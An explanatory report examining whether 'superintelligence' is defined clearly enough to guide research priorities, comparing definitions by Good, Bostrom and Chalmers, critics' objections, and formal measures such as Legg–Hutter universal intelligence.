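# Is superintelligence defined well enough to set research priorities?

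## What do people mean by superintelligence?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than any human in almost every field. Discussion of it is mostly about artificial intelligence (AI), and usually starts with the less capable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about machines beyond that level since the 1960s, and technology companies now name laboratories after the idea. Much of the writing is about the danger that people might be unable to control a system far better than they are at science, planning and persuasion.

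Researchers disagree about how much research superintelligence deserves, and part of the disagreement is about the word itself. Critics call the concept too vague to measure, test or plan around, and conclude that it should be a low priority. Defenders think it is clear enough to identify a danger and start work. The term has several definitions, which require quite different levels of ability, though both sides tend to speak as if there were only one.

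### The main definitions

The oldest definition still in regular use comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people and could design a still better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014).

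Well before that book, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

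Most later writers quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, by which an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This report uses the word in that sense unless it names another author. Bostrom called the definition tentative. It excludes a program that is good only at chess, and he proposed labels such as "engineering superintelligence" for superhuman ability within one field. In the next chapter, he described superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, remarked that this was "still quite vague", and divided the idea into three forms.

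A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Nick Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. An emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of the original brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom imagined a planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 such people alive at once.

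Nick Bostrom defined a quality superintelligence as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking. He resorted to a comparison with animals to explain the difference, saying that its intelligence would be at least as far above ours as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He admitted that the idea is murky, since nobody has encountered a mind smarter than the smartest humans.

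*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The post also questions whether the collective form belongs on the list, since combining many minds looks more like a way to become faster or better than a separate kind of intelligence. Bostrom thought the differences mattered less in the long run, because a superintelligence of any one form could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. Their abilities would still differ at any given moment, and he allowed that there may be no definite ranking among them.

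The same book also sets a much higher bar. In a chapter on how fast machines might improve, Bostrom marked two levels on a chart of machine ability. The lower is that of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, and the upper is the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. He said a system vastly above the upper level has "strong superintelligence".

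In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) instead defined three levels of machine intelligence. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one far beyond that. For "AI++", he suggested a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. In his later reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, he dropped the mouse comparison and wrote only of intelligence "of far greater than human levels".

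### Where the definitions differ

These definitions differ on whom the machine must beat, by how much, and at what.

| Definition | Whom it must outperform | Margin | Range of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans; a chapter later, the best current minds | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
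| Bostrom, strong superintelligence | All of humanity combined | "Vastly" | Intellectual capability overall |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | The gap between that human and a mouse | A single scale of intelligence, with no list of domains |

The comparison class, the people a machine must outperform, makes the largest practical difference. The best physicist alive could not design and build a particle accelerator alone, though thousands of physicists and engineers together have done so. A machine could therefore be well ahead of every individual scientist and still fall short of what they achieve as a group. Other sources use an even wider range of comparisons. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), a critique of the idea that machines will improve themselves explosively, describes the predicted systems as orders of magnitude more intelligent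 than the average human. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets the threshold at outperforming collective human expertise.

The definition also depends on which era's humans are the baseline. Bostrom used humanity in the early twenty-first century, and noted that by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of today's, present-day humanity might already come close to collective superintelligence. Chalmers likewise fixed his baseline at current human standards, so that people who improved their own brains would not raise it.

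Even "human level" is loosely defined. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, another post from the group that discussed Bostrom's book, asks which humans a "human-level" machine has to match, how many of them, and at which tasks. The post points out that if the standard is replacing most people in their jobs, farm machinery met it long ago. Bostrom reported that some of the AI researchers interviewed on the subject found "human level" ill-defined or misleading. A term that means "far above human level" has the same problem, but it matters less as the distance grows, because a machine can be clearly above human level even when the exact level is uncertain.

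The words "far", "much" and "greatly" don't specify how large the margin over human intelligence must be. The animal comparisons don't quantify it either, and they imply different margins, since a chimpanzee is much closer to us than a mouse is. Speed is the exception, because we can measure how many times faster one system finishes a task than another. But Chalmers stipulated that an increase in speed with no other relevant change is not an increase in intelligence, so a leading definition excludes the form of superintelligence that is easiest to measure. The emulation that writes a thesis in an afternoon is a superintelligence by Bostrom's account but, if only its speed has changed, not even AI+ by Chalmers's.

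Good's argument depends on his definition covering "all" intellectual activities, whereas Bostrom's covers "virtually all" domains of interest. Because Good's machine excels at all intellectual activities, it excels at designing machines by definition. "Virtually all" permits exceptions, and machine design could be one of them. Anyone who starts from Bostrom's definition and wants Good's conclusion must argue separately that the system would be good at building its successors. The phrase "of interest" also doesn't specify whose interest counts. Bostrom plainly wanted breadth. Bats already beat people at interpreting sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic, and he thought the deeper issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board.

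Bostrom's usage changed between 1998 and 2014. In 1998 he did not count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because it cannot hold a conversation. In 2014 he counted an imaginary planet with a million times Earth's population as a loosely integrated collective superintelligence, although it could not hold a conversation either. In 1998 he also listed wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence must excel, but in 2014 he was willing to call an organisation superintelligent if it could solve almost any intellectual problem, even if it neglected the largest risks until it destroyed itself.

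Good, Bostrom and Chalmers all leave some matters open, mostly on purpose. Good wrote of a machine, but for Bostrom the intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Bostrom also set aside whether it would have conscious experience, in 1998 and again in 2014. Chalmers did much the same by judging intelligence wholly by behaviour. He argued that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world, whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. None of the definitions includes a goal. A superintelligence could be obedient, indifferent or hostile and still meet all three, which is why Good had to add docility as a separate condition.

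### Four different complaints

Someone who calls superintelligence "too vague" to study may be making any of four complaints, and a response to one often doesn't address the others.

The first is vagueness in the strict sense. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that its meaning doesn't settle. For example, a man of 1.60 metres is not tall and a man of 2.10 metres is, but the meaning of "tall" doesn't settle whether a man of 1.80 metres is, even if we know his height to the millimetre. "Superintelligence" is vague in this way because neither "greatly" nor "virtually all" in its definition has a sharp boundary. It also has clear cases. A system that beat every person and every institution by a wide margin at every intellectual task would count as superintelligent on every reasonable reading of the definition.

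Ambiguity is a different fault, in which a word has more than one distinct meaning. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a business that holds money, with no borderline cases between them. "Superintelligence" is ambiguous to the extent that one author uses it for a mind that surpasses every individual human and another for a mind that surpasses all of humanity combined. Authors can easily fix this by stating which meaning they intend and keeping to it.

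A third complaint is that nobody can measure superintelligence, because it lacks an operational definition, one that specifies which test or measurement decides whether the term applies. Fever has such a definition, a thermometer reading above an agreed figure. But something can be real without a test for it. Most people can name the kindest person they know, and physicians treated fevers for centuries before they had thermometers, though they must have disagreed more about the mild ones. Computer scientists have proposed formal measures of intelligence, but whether any of them could serve as a test for superintelligence is a technical question.

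Finally, a critic may mean that the word refers to something that can't exist. "Perpetual-motion machine" has a clear meaning, but physics forbids such machines. Superintelligence would likewise be impossible if humans were already at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Chalmers considered this possibility, along with the possibility that our own limits stop us from building anything more intelligent than ourselves. He found neither very plausible but thought both worth mentioning. A critic who believes superintelligence is impossible needs evidence about minds and computers, because showing that the word is vague doesn't support that claim.

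One objection overlaps with both of the last two complaints. Chalmers acknowledged that his ladder assumes that intelligence is a real property and that different systems can meaningfully be ranked by it. Someone might deny that any single property is intelligence, in which case there is nothing for a machine to have far more of. Or someone might accept the property but deny that humans and machines can be compared by it. To address the objection, Chalmers restated his argument in terms of particular abilities, such as skill at programming, without using the word "intelligence".

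### Priority, and what a concept is for

The critics' conclusion is about priority, the share of attention and money that a problem should get. People commonly judge priority by a problem's scale (how much good or harm is at stake), tractability (how much additional effort would achieve) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already receives). Neglectedness matters because the first ten researchers on a question usually find out more than ten who join a thousand. An enormous, neglected problem can still rank at the bottom if more effort would achieve little. For example, nobody should fund work on the eventual death of the sun this year, because there is nothing useful to do.

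Two of these considerations appear in Chalmers's 2010 paper, though he did not present them as a system. On scale, he wrote that an intelligence explosion could bring a cure for all known diseases or an end to the human race, so even a small chance of an explosion is worth some thought. On neglect, he observed that academics had mostly ignored the subject and left it to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, perhaps because it seemed speculative. AI companies now employ teams to work on controlling superintelligent systems, so the argument from neglect needs current figures.

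How clear a concept has to be depends on what it is used for. A host who sees a guest sway towards the door with car keys knows enough to take the keys without defining "drunk", but a prosecutor needs a definition. Legislators have therefore set a blood alcohol limit, knowing that some drivers just under it are more dangerous than others just over it. They accepted a slightly arbitrary line because courts have to reach the same verdict on the same facts.

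"Superintelligence" could likewise be defined well enough to help people notice a danger but too vaguely for a test or a law. To notice the danger, people need only agree on some clear cases and on why those would be hard to control. A test has to give the same result whoever runs it, and a company has to be able to tell whether a law will apply to a system before training it. Bostrom was writing to help people notice the danger. When he defined speed superintelligence, he deliberately left the word "much" somewhat vague and trusted readers to interpret it sensibly. A legislator who borrowed his wording would have to replace "much" with a figure and decide who measures it.

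## Why do critics call the concept too vague to deserve priority?

Critics who call superintelligence vague usually mean more than that the word has blurred edges. They think the blur stops people from doing useful research, and that attention and money should go to other problems. Most of them argue for only part of this. In full, the argument is:

1. Intelligence has no agreed definition.
2. So "far more intelligent than any human" has no clear sense.
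3. So nobody can test claims about superintelligence.
4. So research on superintelligence cannot progress.
5. So it should rank below problems that people can specify.

Some AI researchers hold something like step 1. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes three of them on when human-level AI would arrive. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI association AAAI, replied that he did not accept the notion as meaningful. William Uther and Alan Bundy thought it was poorly defined. All three were talking about human-level AI, not AI far above that level.

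The web developer Maciej Cegłowski comes closest to arguing for all five steps in his conference talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He called general intelligence "famously slippery" (step 1) and doubted that intelligence is a quantity anyone can maximise (step 2). He compared worry about AI to string theory, because experiments can't test it (step 3), and our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy (step 4). He wanted people to work instead on the harm that machine learning already does, such as surveillance (step 5).

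Other critics accept less of the argument. The investor Keith Adams accepts step 1 and a milder version of step 3. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) both deny that intelligence is a single quantity, which supports step 2. The forum writer 1a3orn thinks talk of superintelligence is muddled, but wants people to restate the claims and test them.

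### Woolly definitions

In his "argument from wooly definitions", Cegłowski said that general intelligence can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language, or the capacity to make correct predictions, depending on the context. He was especially suspicious of the idea that intelligence is like processor speed, so that a smart enough machine could imitate any lesser mind, and pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier.

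He then argued that because we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, we don't know whether it can be maximised. Human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, he suggested, and anything much smarter might be crippled by despair or spend all its time in contemplation.

That last point is about minds rather than the word's meaning. It could be true, but Cegłowski offered little evidence beyond the example of a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. Biology does impose trade-offs on brains, which have to fit through a birth canal and run on food. Computers don't have those two constraints, though they may have others.

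The trade-off argument also assumes that "much smarter than a human" means something, or there would be nothing that could despair. So do the examples of Hawking's cat and the emus that outlasted Australian soldiers sent to kill them in the 1930s, which Cegłowski used to argue that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee control. A prediction can't be both meaningless and mistaken. He could reply that the idea is probably false even if it means something, but he would then have to defend his complaint about definitions without these examples.

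Matthew Gray answered the talk point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). He read the complaint about definitions as a charge of equivocation, in which "A implies B" and "B implies C" each sound right only because B changes its meaning. He agreed that a lot of poor futurism does this but knew of no case in Bostrom's work. He wrote that the best arguments do use vague terms, because nobody has a good formal understanding of the concepts, but that this is a different fault. His reply addresses a more specific charge than the one Cegłowski made, and it does not address the trade-off.

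Gray also claimed that the debate changes little without the term "general intelligence", and he restated the argument without it. Human brains solve many kinds of problem with overlapping abilities. People with more working memory or faster thinking do better at almost every demanding mental task. The abilities that make us better than mice at building submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes, so they must be fairly general. Such abilities help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts. Even designing and aiming a rifle are mental tasks. Machines should gain more than people do from working on their own abilities, because better hardware and software make it easier to produce further improvements in both.

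The paraphrase does show that the case is more than a play on words, because a psychologist can check whether working memory helps across tasks, and an engineer can measure how far AI tools speed up the building of better ones. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, complains that people use "intelligence" as an explanation in its own right. Saying that a machine sorted a list by "thinking" explains nothing until someone names the sorting method. The paraphrase avoids this fault because Gray named memory, speed and ease of redesign.

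But the term "computational ability" has the same vagueness. Gray said his view depends partly on the belief that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. If the term means calculations per second, we can measure it, but the claim is weak. Gray himself noted that all the computing power in the universe could not break a 2048-bit RSA key, a common kind of encryption key, by brute force. If it means general problem-solving skill, the claim is more plausible, but the term is then a synonym for intelligence.

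His evidence for overlapping abilities also comes from humans. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to Davis's review of Bostrom's book, acknowledges that many human abilities correlate with one easily measured number, but finds no obvious reason to expect an equally informative number for machines.

Chalmers's restatement, which the reply to Davis quotes, is a better paraphrase. It uses programming ability, which people can at least test. Suppose we can create systems that program better than we do, and those systems can create others that program better still. If programming ability goes together with various other reasoning abilities, those abilities will explode too, unless something intervenes.

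The restatement also makes the argument's gaps easier to find. MIRI's reply to Davis lists as open questions whether a machine might keep getting better at programming while its grasp of psychology lagged far behind, and whether self-improvement would accelerate or keep stalling. Nothing in the argument shows that such a machine would be dangerous. *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) agrees with Chalmers that it doesn't matter whether a truly general capacity called intelligence exists, but adds that the link between intelligence and power does matter, since something might be extremely smart but unable to act.

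### Computational hardness

Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, wants to replace the word "intelligence" with "hardness". Adams founded Facebook AI Research and was chief architect at the software company Slack. He is now at Pebblebed, an investment firm that backs technical start-ups, and a podcast listed on the firm's website calls him its founder. Adams argues against a halt to AI development, and as a technology investor he has something to lose from one, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

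He argues that no solid concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to intelligence, so nobody can prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. Abbreviations such as AGI only make it sound technical. The meaning of the ordinary word also keeps changing, because people stop calling a mental process intelligence once they know how to build it.

"Hard", on the other hand, has an exact meaning in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with its size. Adams's examples include finding the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start, and picking the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. He describes such problems as NP-complete, which means roughly that a computer can check an answer quickly but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Most experts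 believe no quick way exists, though nobody has proved it. Since the theory classifies problems rather than the machines that solve them, its limits would apply to a superintelligence too.

Such a limit can be strict. Suppose the best possible method for a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, so each extra item doubles the work. A machine that runs a million times faster than its rival can then handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A more intelligent machine couldn't find a faster method, because none exists.

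However, Bostrom's definition compares machines with people, who face the same limits. A haulage company only needs a shorter route than its competitors have, not the shortest possible one. In the 1980s computer scientists proved that chess on boards of unlimited size is intractable, which is more than anyone has proved about the route problem, yet computers beat every human at chess on the ordinary board. The route problem is also as hard for chimpanzees as it is for humans, but that hasn't stopped humans from gaining power over them.

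Hardness results also tend to describe the worst case. A problem can count as hard because some versions of it defeat every quick method, even if most versions people meet are easy. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against this kind of argument, adds that such arguments ignore extra computing resources, constant factors and the large rewards that a small advantage can bring. A constant factor is a speed-up that stays the same whatever the size of the problem. Complexity theorists usually disregard it, but it would matter to a general whose staff could plan a thousand times faster than the enemy's.

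*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical implications for the limits of AI or people. That is too strong, since encryption is practical and depends on hard problems. Adams would like people who fear AI to build barriers from such problems, as cryptographers do. This is reasonable up to a point, but cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones, and they mostly have to assume this hardness without proof. An attacker can also bypass the mathematics by exploiting a bug or deceiving someone who holds the key. Cegłowski, who shares Adams's low opinion of the superintelligence argument, remarked that we can't even build a secure webcam.

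Computational hardness would matter more if the difficulty of designing each better AI grew faster than the designers' ability. That would slow or stop an intelligence explosion. We can't tell from complexity theory whether this is so, partly because a designer only has to improve on the last system, not build the best one possible.

Adams's conclusion is narrower than step 5. He calls the worries "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures", by which he means measures such as nationalising the industry and banning whole branches of research. Someone could agree and still fund a few dozen researchers. His other objection bears more directly on research: he opposes an expensive, open-ended search for safety when nobody would know how to test a proposed solution. But he asks for a formal theory at least as strict as complexity theory before anyone considers such steps, and governments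 prepare for wars and epidemics without such a theory.

### "Believing in superintelligence"

The LessWrong writer 1a3orn objects to the phrase "believes in superintelligence", arguing that it combines several separate factual questions into a label for which camp someone belongs to. 1a3orn would prefer that people avoid the phrase and state the specific predictions they disagree on, in a form that evidence could at least in theory refute.

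In one reply, someone asked for a short way to say that an intelligence explosion might continue without slowing much and produce technology that humans could not understand and that would crush human technology in a conflict. The response was that a short phrase would be a bad idea because it would hide the sentence's three or so claims.

Another reader defended the phrase by defining a superintelligence as something that can do any work a human can do at a computer, with no loss in performance. By this definition, no superintelligence exists as long as engineers and accountants still have a function other than taking responsibility when things go wrong. This test is usable, but it sets a much lower standard than Bostrom's. A machine that merely matches people at computer work is closer to AGI, so the defence is another example of the problem 1a3orn describes.

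A longer argument on the same forum, the post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, had a similar flaw. It discusses Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The post defines believing in superintelligence as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would bring much more power to steer the world, and that building it is practical. A commenter objected that Amodei's country of geniuses is definitely smarter than a human, and that Bostrom's definition doesn't mention impact. The post should have said that Amodei expects superintelligence to have less impact than its author does. The author admitted to using the word sloppily, for a "bundle of concepts" and beliefs about the world.

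Another commenter then distinguished possible disagreements about how much intelligence is achievable, how strongly the world resists change, and whether anyone would choose to hold back. In an interview quoted in the discussion, Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence", because biologists have to run experiments and new medicines have to pass through regulation. One reader found this extremely overconfident, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data. This is a real disagreement that evidence could narrow. Researchers could, for instance, record how much of the time spent developing a drug goes to thinking and how much to trials.

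1a3orn's complaint is fair, but it doesn't support step 3, because people can test some of the claims individually even when they can't test them all together.

### Which steps need evidence, and which are logical

Step 1 is a claim about how people use a word, and the evidence for it is mixed. MIRI's 2013 article cites a survey by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions of intelligence converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is more agreement than the critics allow, although there is still plenty of room to disagree about what counts as a "wide range".

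Step 2 doesn't follow logically from step 1. Doctors disagree about how to define health, yet an Olympic rower is far healthier than a patient in intensive care. Such a difference can even be measured. In its reply to Davis, MIRI calculates that a scientist who thought a million times faster than a human would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, though it concedes that the work might still have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Whether a machine could be far ahead of people in virtually all domains is an empirical question. The answer depends on whether abilities improve together and whether there are trade-offs like the one Cegłowski imagined.

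Step 3 follows from step 2, because nobody can test a claim that has no clear meaning. But even if step 2 were false, step 3 could still be true because there is no superintelligence to test. Cegłowski's comparison with string theory fits this second reason better, because physicists state string theory in precise mathematics but have difficulty finding an experiment to test it. Gray called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem". The size of that problem depends on how much researchers can learn from existing systems, which is also a question of evidence.

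The inference from step 3 to step 4 needs evidence about how research works. MIRI's example is the self-driving car, which had only vague definitions from the 1930s onwards. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip, and nobody had to decide first whether that counted as self-driving. The engineers did have precise measures, such as accident rates, and real cars to apply them to. Gray described two ways of working without the finished machine. Some researchers study problems that already arise in a milder form in present systems. Others ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, which makes a proposal simple enough for colleagues to find mistakes in it. Neither method guarantees progress, but both let other people check the work and find errors.

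Students of superintelligence may be making a mistake similar to that of the alchemists Cegłowski describes. The alchemists kept laboratory notebooks and rightly believed that matter consists of tiny particles, but their equipment was too imprecise for them to discover that the products of a reaction weigh as much as the ingredients. Fascinated by mercury, they put it at the centre of their system, where it didn't belong. But they knew what they meant by gold. They failed because they started too early and with poor instruments, so a sharper definition of their goal would not have helped.

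Step 5 follows from step 4 almost by logic alone, because a problem on which nobody can make progress is not tractable. If progress is only slow or uncertain, the conclusion also depends on what is at stake and what else the money could fund. Critics can also reach step 5 without objecting to the definition. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, for example, blames the eccentric way a few companies pursue AI.

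Late in the talk, Cegłowski quoted a remark about people who contemplate the infinite instead of fixing the drains, and die of cholera. He feared that thinking about superintelligence distracts the industry from the harm the industry already does. Gray thought that attention to one danger probably draws attention to related ones, and that starting early wastes little effort if the problem proves easy and saves a lot if it proves hard. Funding records and researchers' careers could help to settle whether one kind of research crowds out the other, but neither Cegłowski nor Gray cited any such evidence.

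## Can "far more intelligent than any human" be measured?

Measuring whether a machine is far more intelligent than any human requires ranking the two and determining how big the gap is. If intelligence were a single number, like height, one scale would be enough for both. Computer scientists have proposed an exact scale, so "far more intelligent than any human" can have a precise meaning, but the scores depend on a choice that nobody knows how to settle. Some critics go further and deny that any single scale could be right. Machines can also be compared with people without a single scale.

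### The Legg–Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the definition on which their survey had converged, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score. The agent, π, is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment, μ, is a game, a task or a whole world that returns an observation and a reward after each action. Σ means that the rest of the formula is calculated for every environment and the results are added up.

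V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment. Legg and Hutter capped this total at 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The best policy is always to guess one head if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a good player has to notice and change the guess.

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as its rewards stay under the cap. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave each one a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth. They justified this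 with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, intelligent people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this scale because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and the machine is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI has the highest score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has observed so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A superintelligence could then be defined as a machine whose score is near AIXI's and far above any human's.

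Nobody knows what a human would score on Legg and Hutter's measure. They expected people to do well in very simple environments but were unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who writes the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, thinks every human would score low, since most possible problems are like finding the two pixels of matching colour on a television screen.

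No computer can calculate anyone's exact score either, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, and although nobody can check for every pattern, statisticians have good tests that catch many of them. If passing those tests were the definition, a regular sequence designed to pass them all would count as random. This is a fair answer to critics who want an operational definition before any discussion starts, but someone still has to build the test. Legg and Hutter suggested trying an agent on a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the task "not straightforward".

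Describing the world people live in probably takes a great many bits, so the weights also make that world count for almost nothing in the sum. The ability to outwit every government on Earth would add very little to a machine's score unless the same ability also helped in simpler environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

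### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language. Sorting a list takes one word in a language that has a command for it and many lines in one that doesn't. Kolmogorov complexity likewise depends on the reference machine, the theoretical computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which is harmless for most purposes. But in the Legg–Hutter formula K is an exponent, so a 20-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, provided that the reference machine was simple.

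Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can give any policy a computer can follow, even "do nothing", almost the highest score available. For a given policy, they construct a reference machine on which one environment has a very short program and therefore gets most of the weight. In that environment, an agent receives ordinary rewards as long as it follows the policy, but if it departs from the policy even once, it receives nothing ever again. Leike and Hutter can also bring AIXI's score almost to zero. They find the first action AIXI would take, then give nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to permanent failure and any other leads to permanent success.

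Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Their result refutes the claim that the formula by itself yields one objective ranking with AIXI at the top. The formula still has meaning, because every agent has a definite score once researchers fix a reference machine. The result also doesn't prove that sensible reference machines would disagree about the agents people care about, and Leike and Hutter described the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Changing the reference machine can change which agent scores highest, but that doesn't show that the agents are equally able.

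It is hard to say which machines are natural. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt, based on how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring the chosen machine to be able to imitate an ordinary one with a short program doesn't help much, because about ten extra bits are enough to leave the ordinary environments with only a thousandth of the weight. Someone would also have to decide which machine is ordinary. The formula therefore gives "far more intelligent than any human" many exact meanings, and mathematicians have found no way to choose among them.

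### Many abilities and no agreed weights

The same problem arises with everyday abilities. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He objected to charts, like one in Bostrom's book, that place animals, people and machines along a single line. If such a line existed, he wrote, we should be able to rank parrots, octopuses and gorillas on it, but we have no evidence for how to do so. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person's ability.

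The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, weights each one, and combines a system's scores into a single number. The system might score 3.56 on this model, but there will always be another model that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Vision is their hardest case. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, and it is unclear whether this belongs to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Yet a list without vision would leave out much of what human brains do.

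They also think that the usual lists favor humans. People can carry out their plans in only a few places, and would fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space. They suggest that dismissing a chess program because it can't find its way to city hall is a little like a dolphin dismissing us because we can't navigate by echoes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore propose that researchers drop the idea that AI progresses from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within the same field. They borrow the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a savant system, which is far above humans in some domains and below them in others. Her examples include chatbots that have absorbed more text than anyone could read but struggle to count. Such a system may never resemble a typical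 person, so people waiting for human-like AI as a warning may not get one.

Their case against a single scale is strong, and the theorems about reference machines are a mathematical counterpart to it. But it applies to systems with mixed strengths. Bostrom's definition requires a system to exceed humans in virtually all domains, and doesn't mention a total score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have no difficulty with that idea, and note that a superintelligence with no significant deficits compared to humans would not be a savant. They consider savants much more likely, which is a forecast about what engineers will build. That forecast would be harder to state without the word "superintelligence". Kelly calls "smarter than humans" meaningless, but he made a similar forecast when he wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better".

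### Test scores and general ability

Defenders of a single scale can point to the correlation among human mental abilities, which the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed to a general factor, *g*. A general factor is compatible with many abilities, and psychologists often describe a hierarchy with *g* at the top and more specialised skills below. The correlation also makes the choice of weights less important, because if one person is better than another at nearly everything, almost any weighting ranks them the same way.

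Similarly, AI models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others, as Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability*, an essay on the difficulty of measuring AI progress. The correlation is strong enough for the research group Epoch AI to summarise dozens of benchmarks in one index, much as an IQ score summarises a person's test results.

However, the number that summarises people and the number that summarises models don't match well. Lewis thinks each works because human brains are built alike, and so are language models. If models sat IQ tests, or people sat AI benchmarks, the results would still fit a common factor, but much less clearly. Legg and Hutter pointed out that IQ tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of separate programs, each written for one type of question. Such a collection could score respectably and be almost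 useless at anything else.

IQ is especially unsuitable for measuring intelligence far above the human level. It is a person's rank among other people, converted to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that curve, only about one person in eight billion would reach 195, so there is nobody to compare with a machine that supposedly scores 300.

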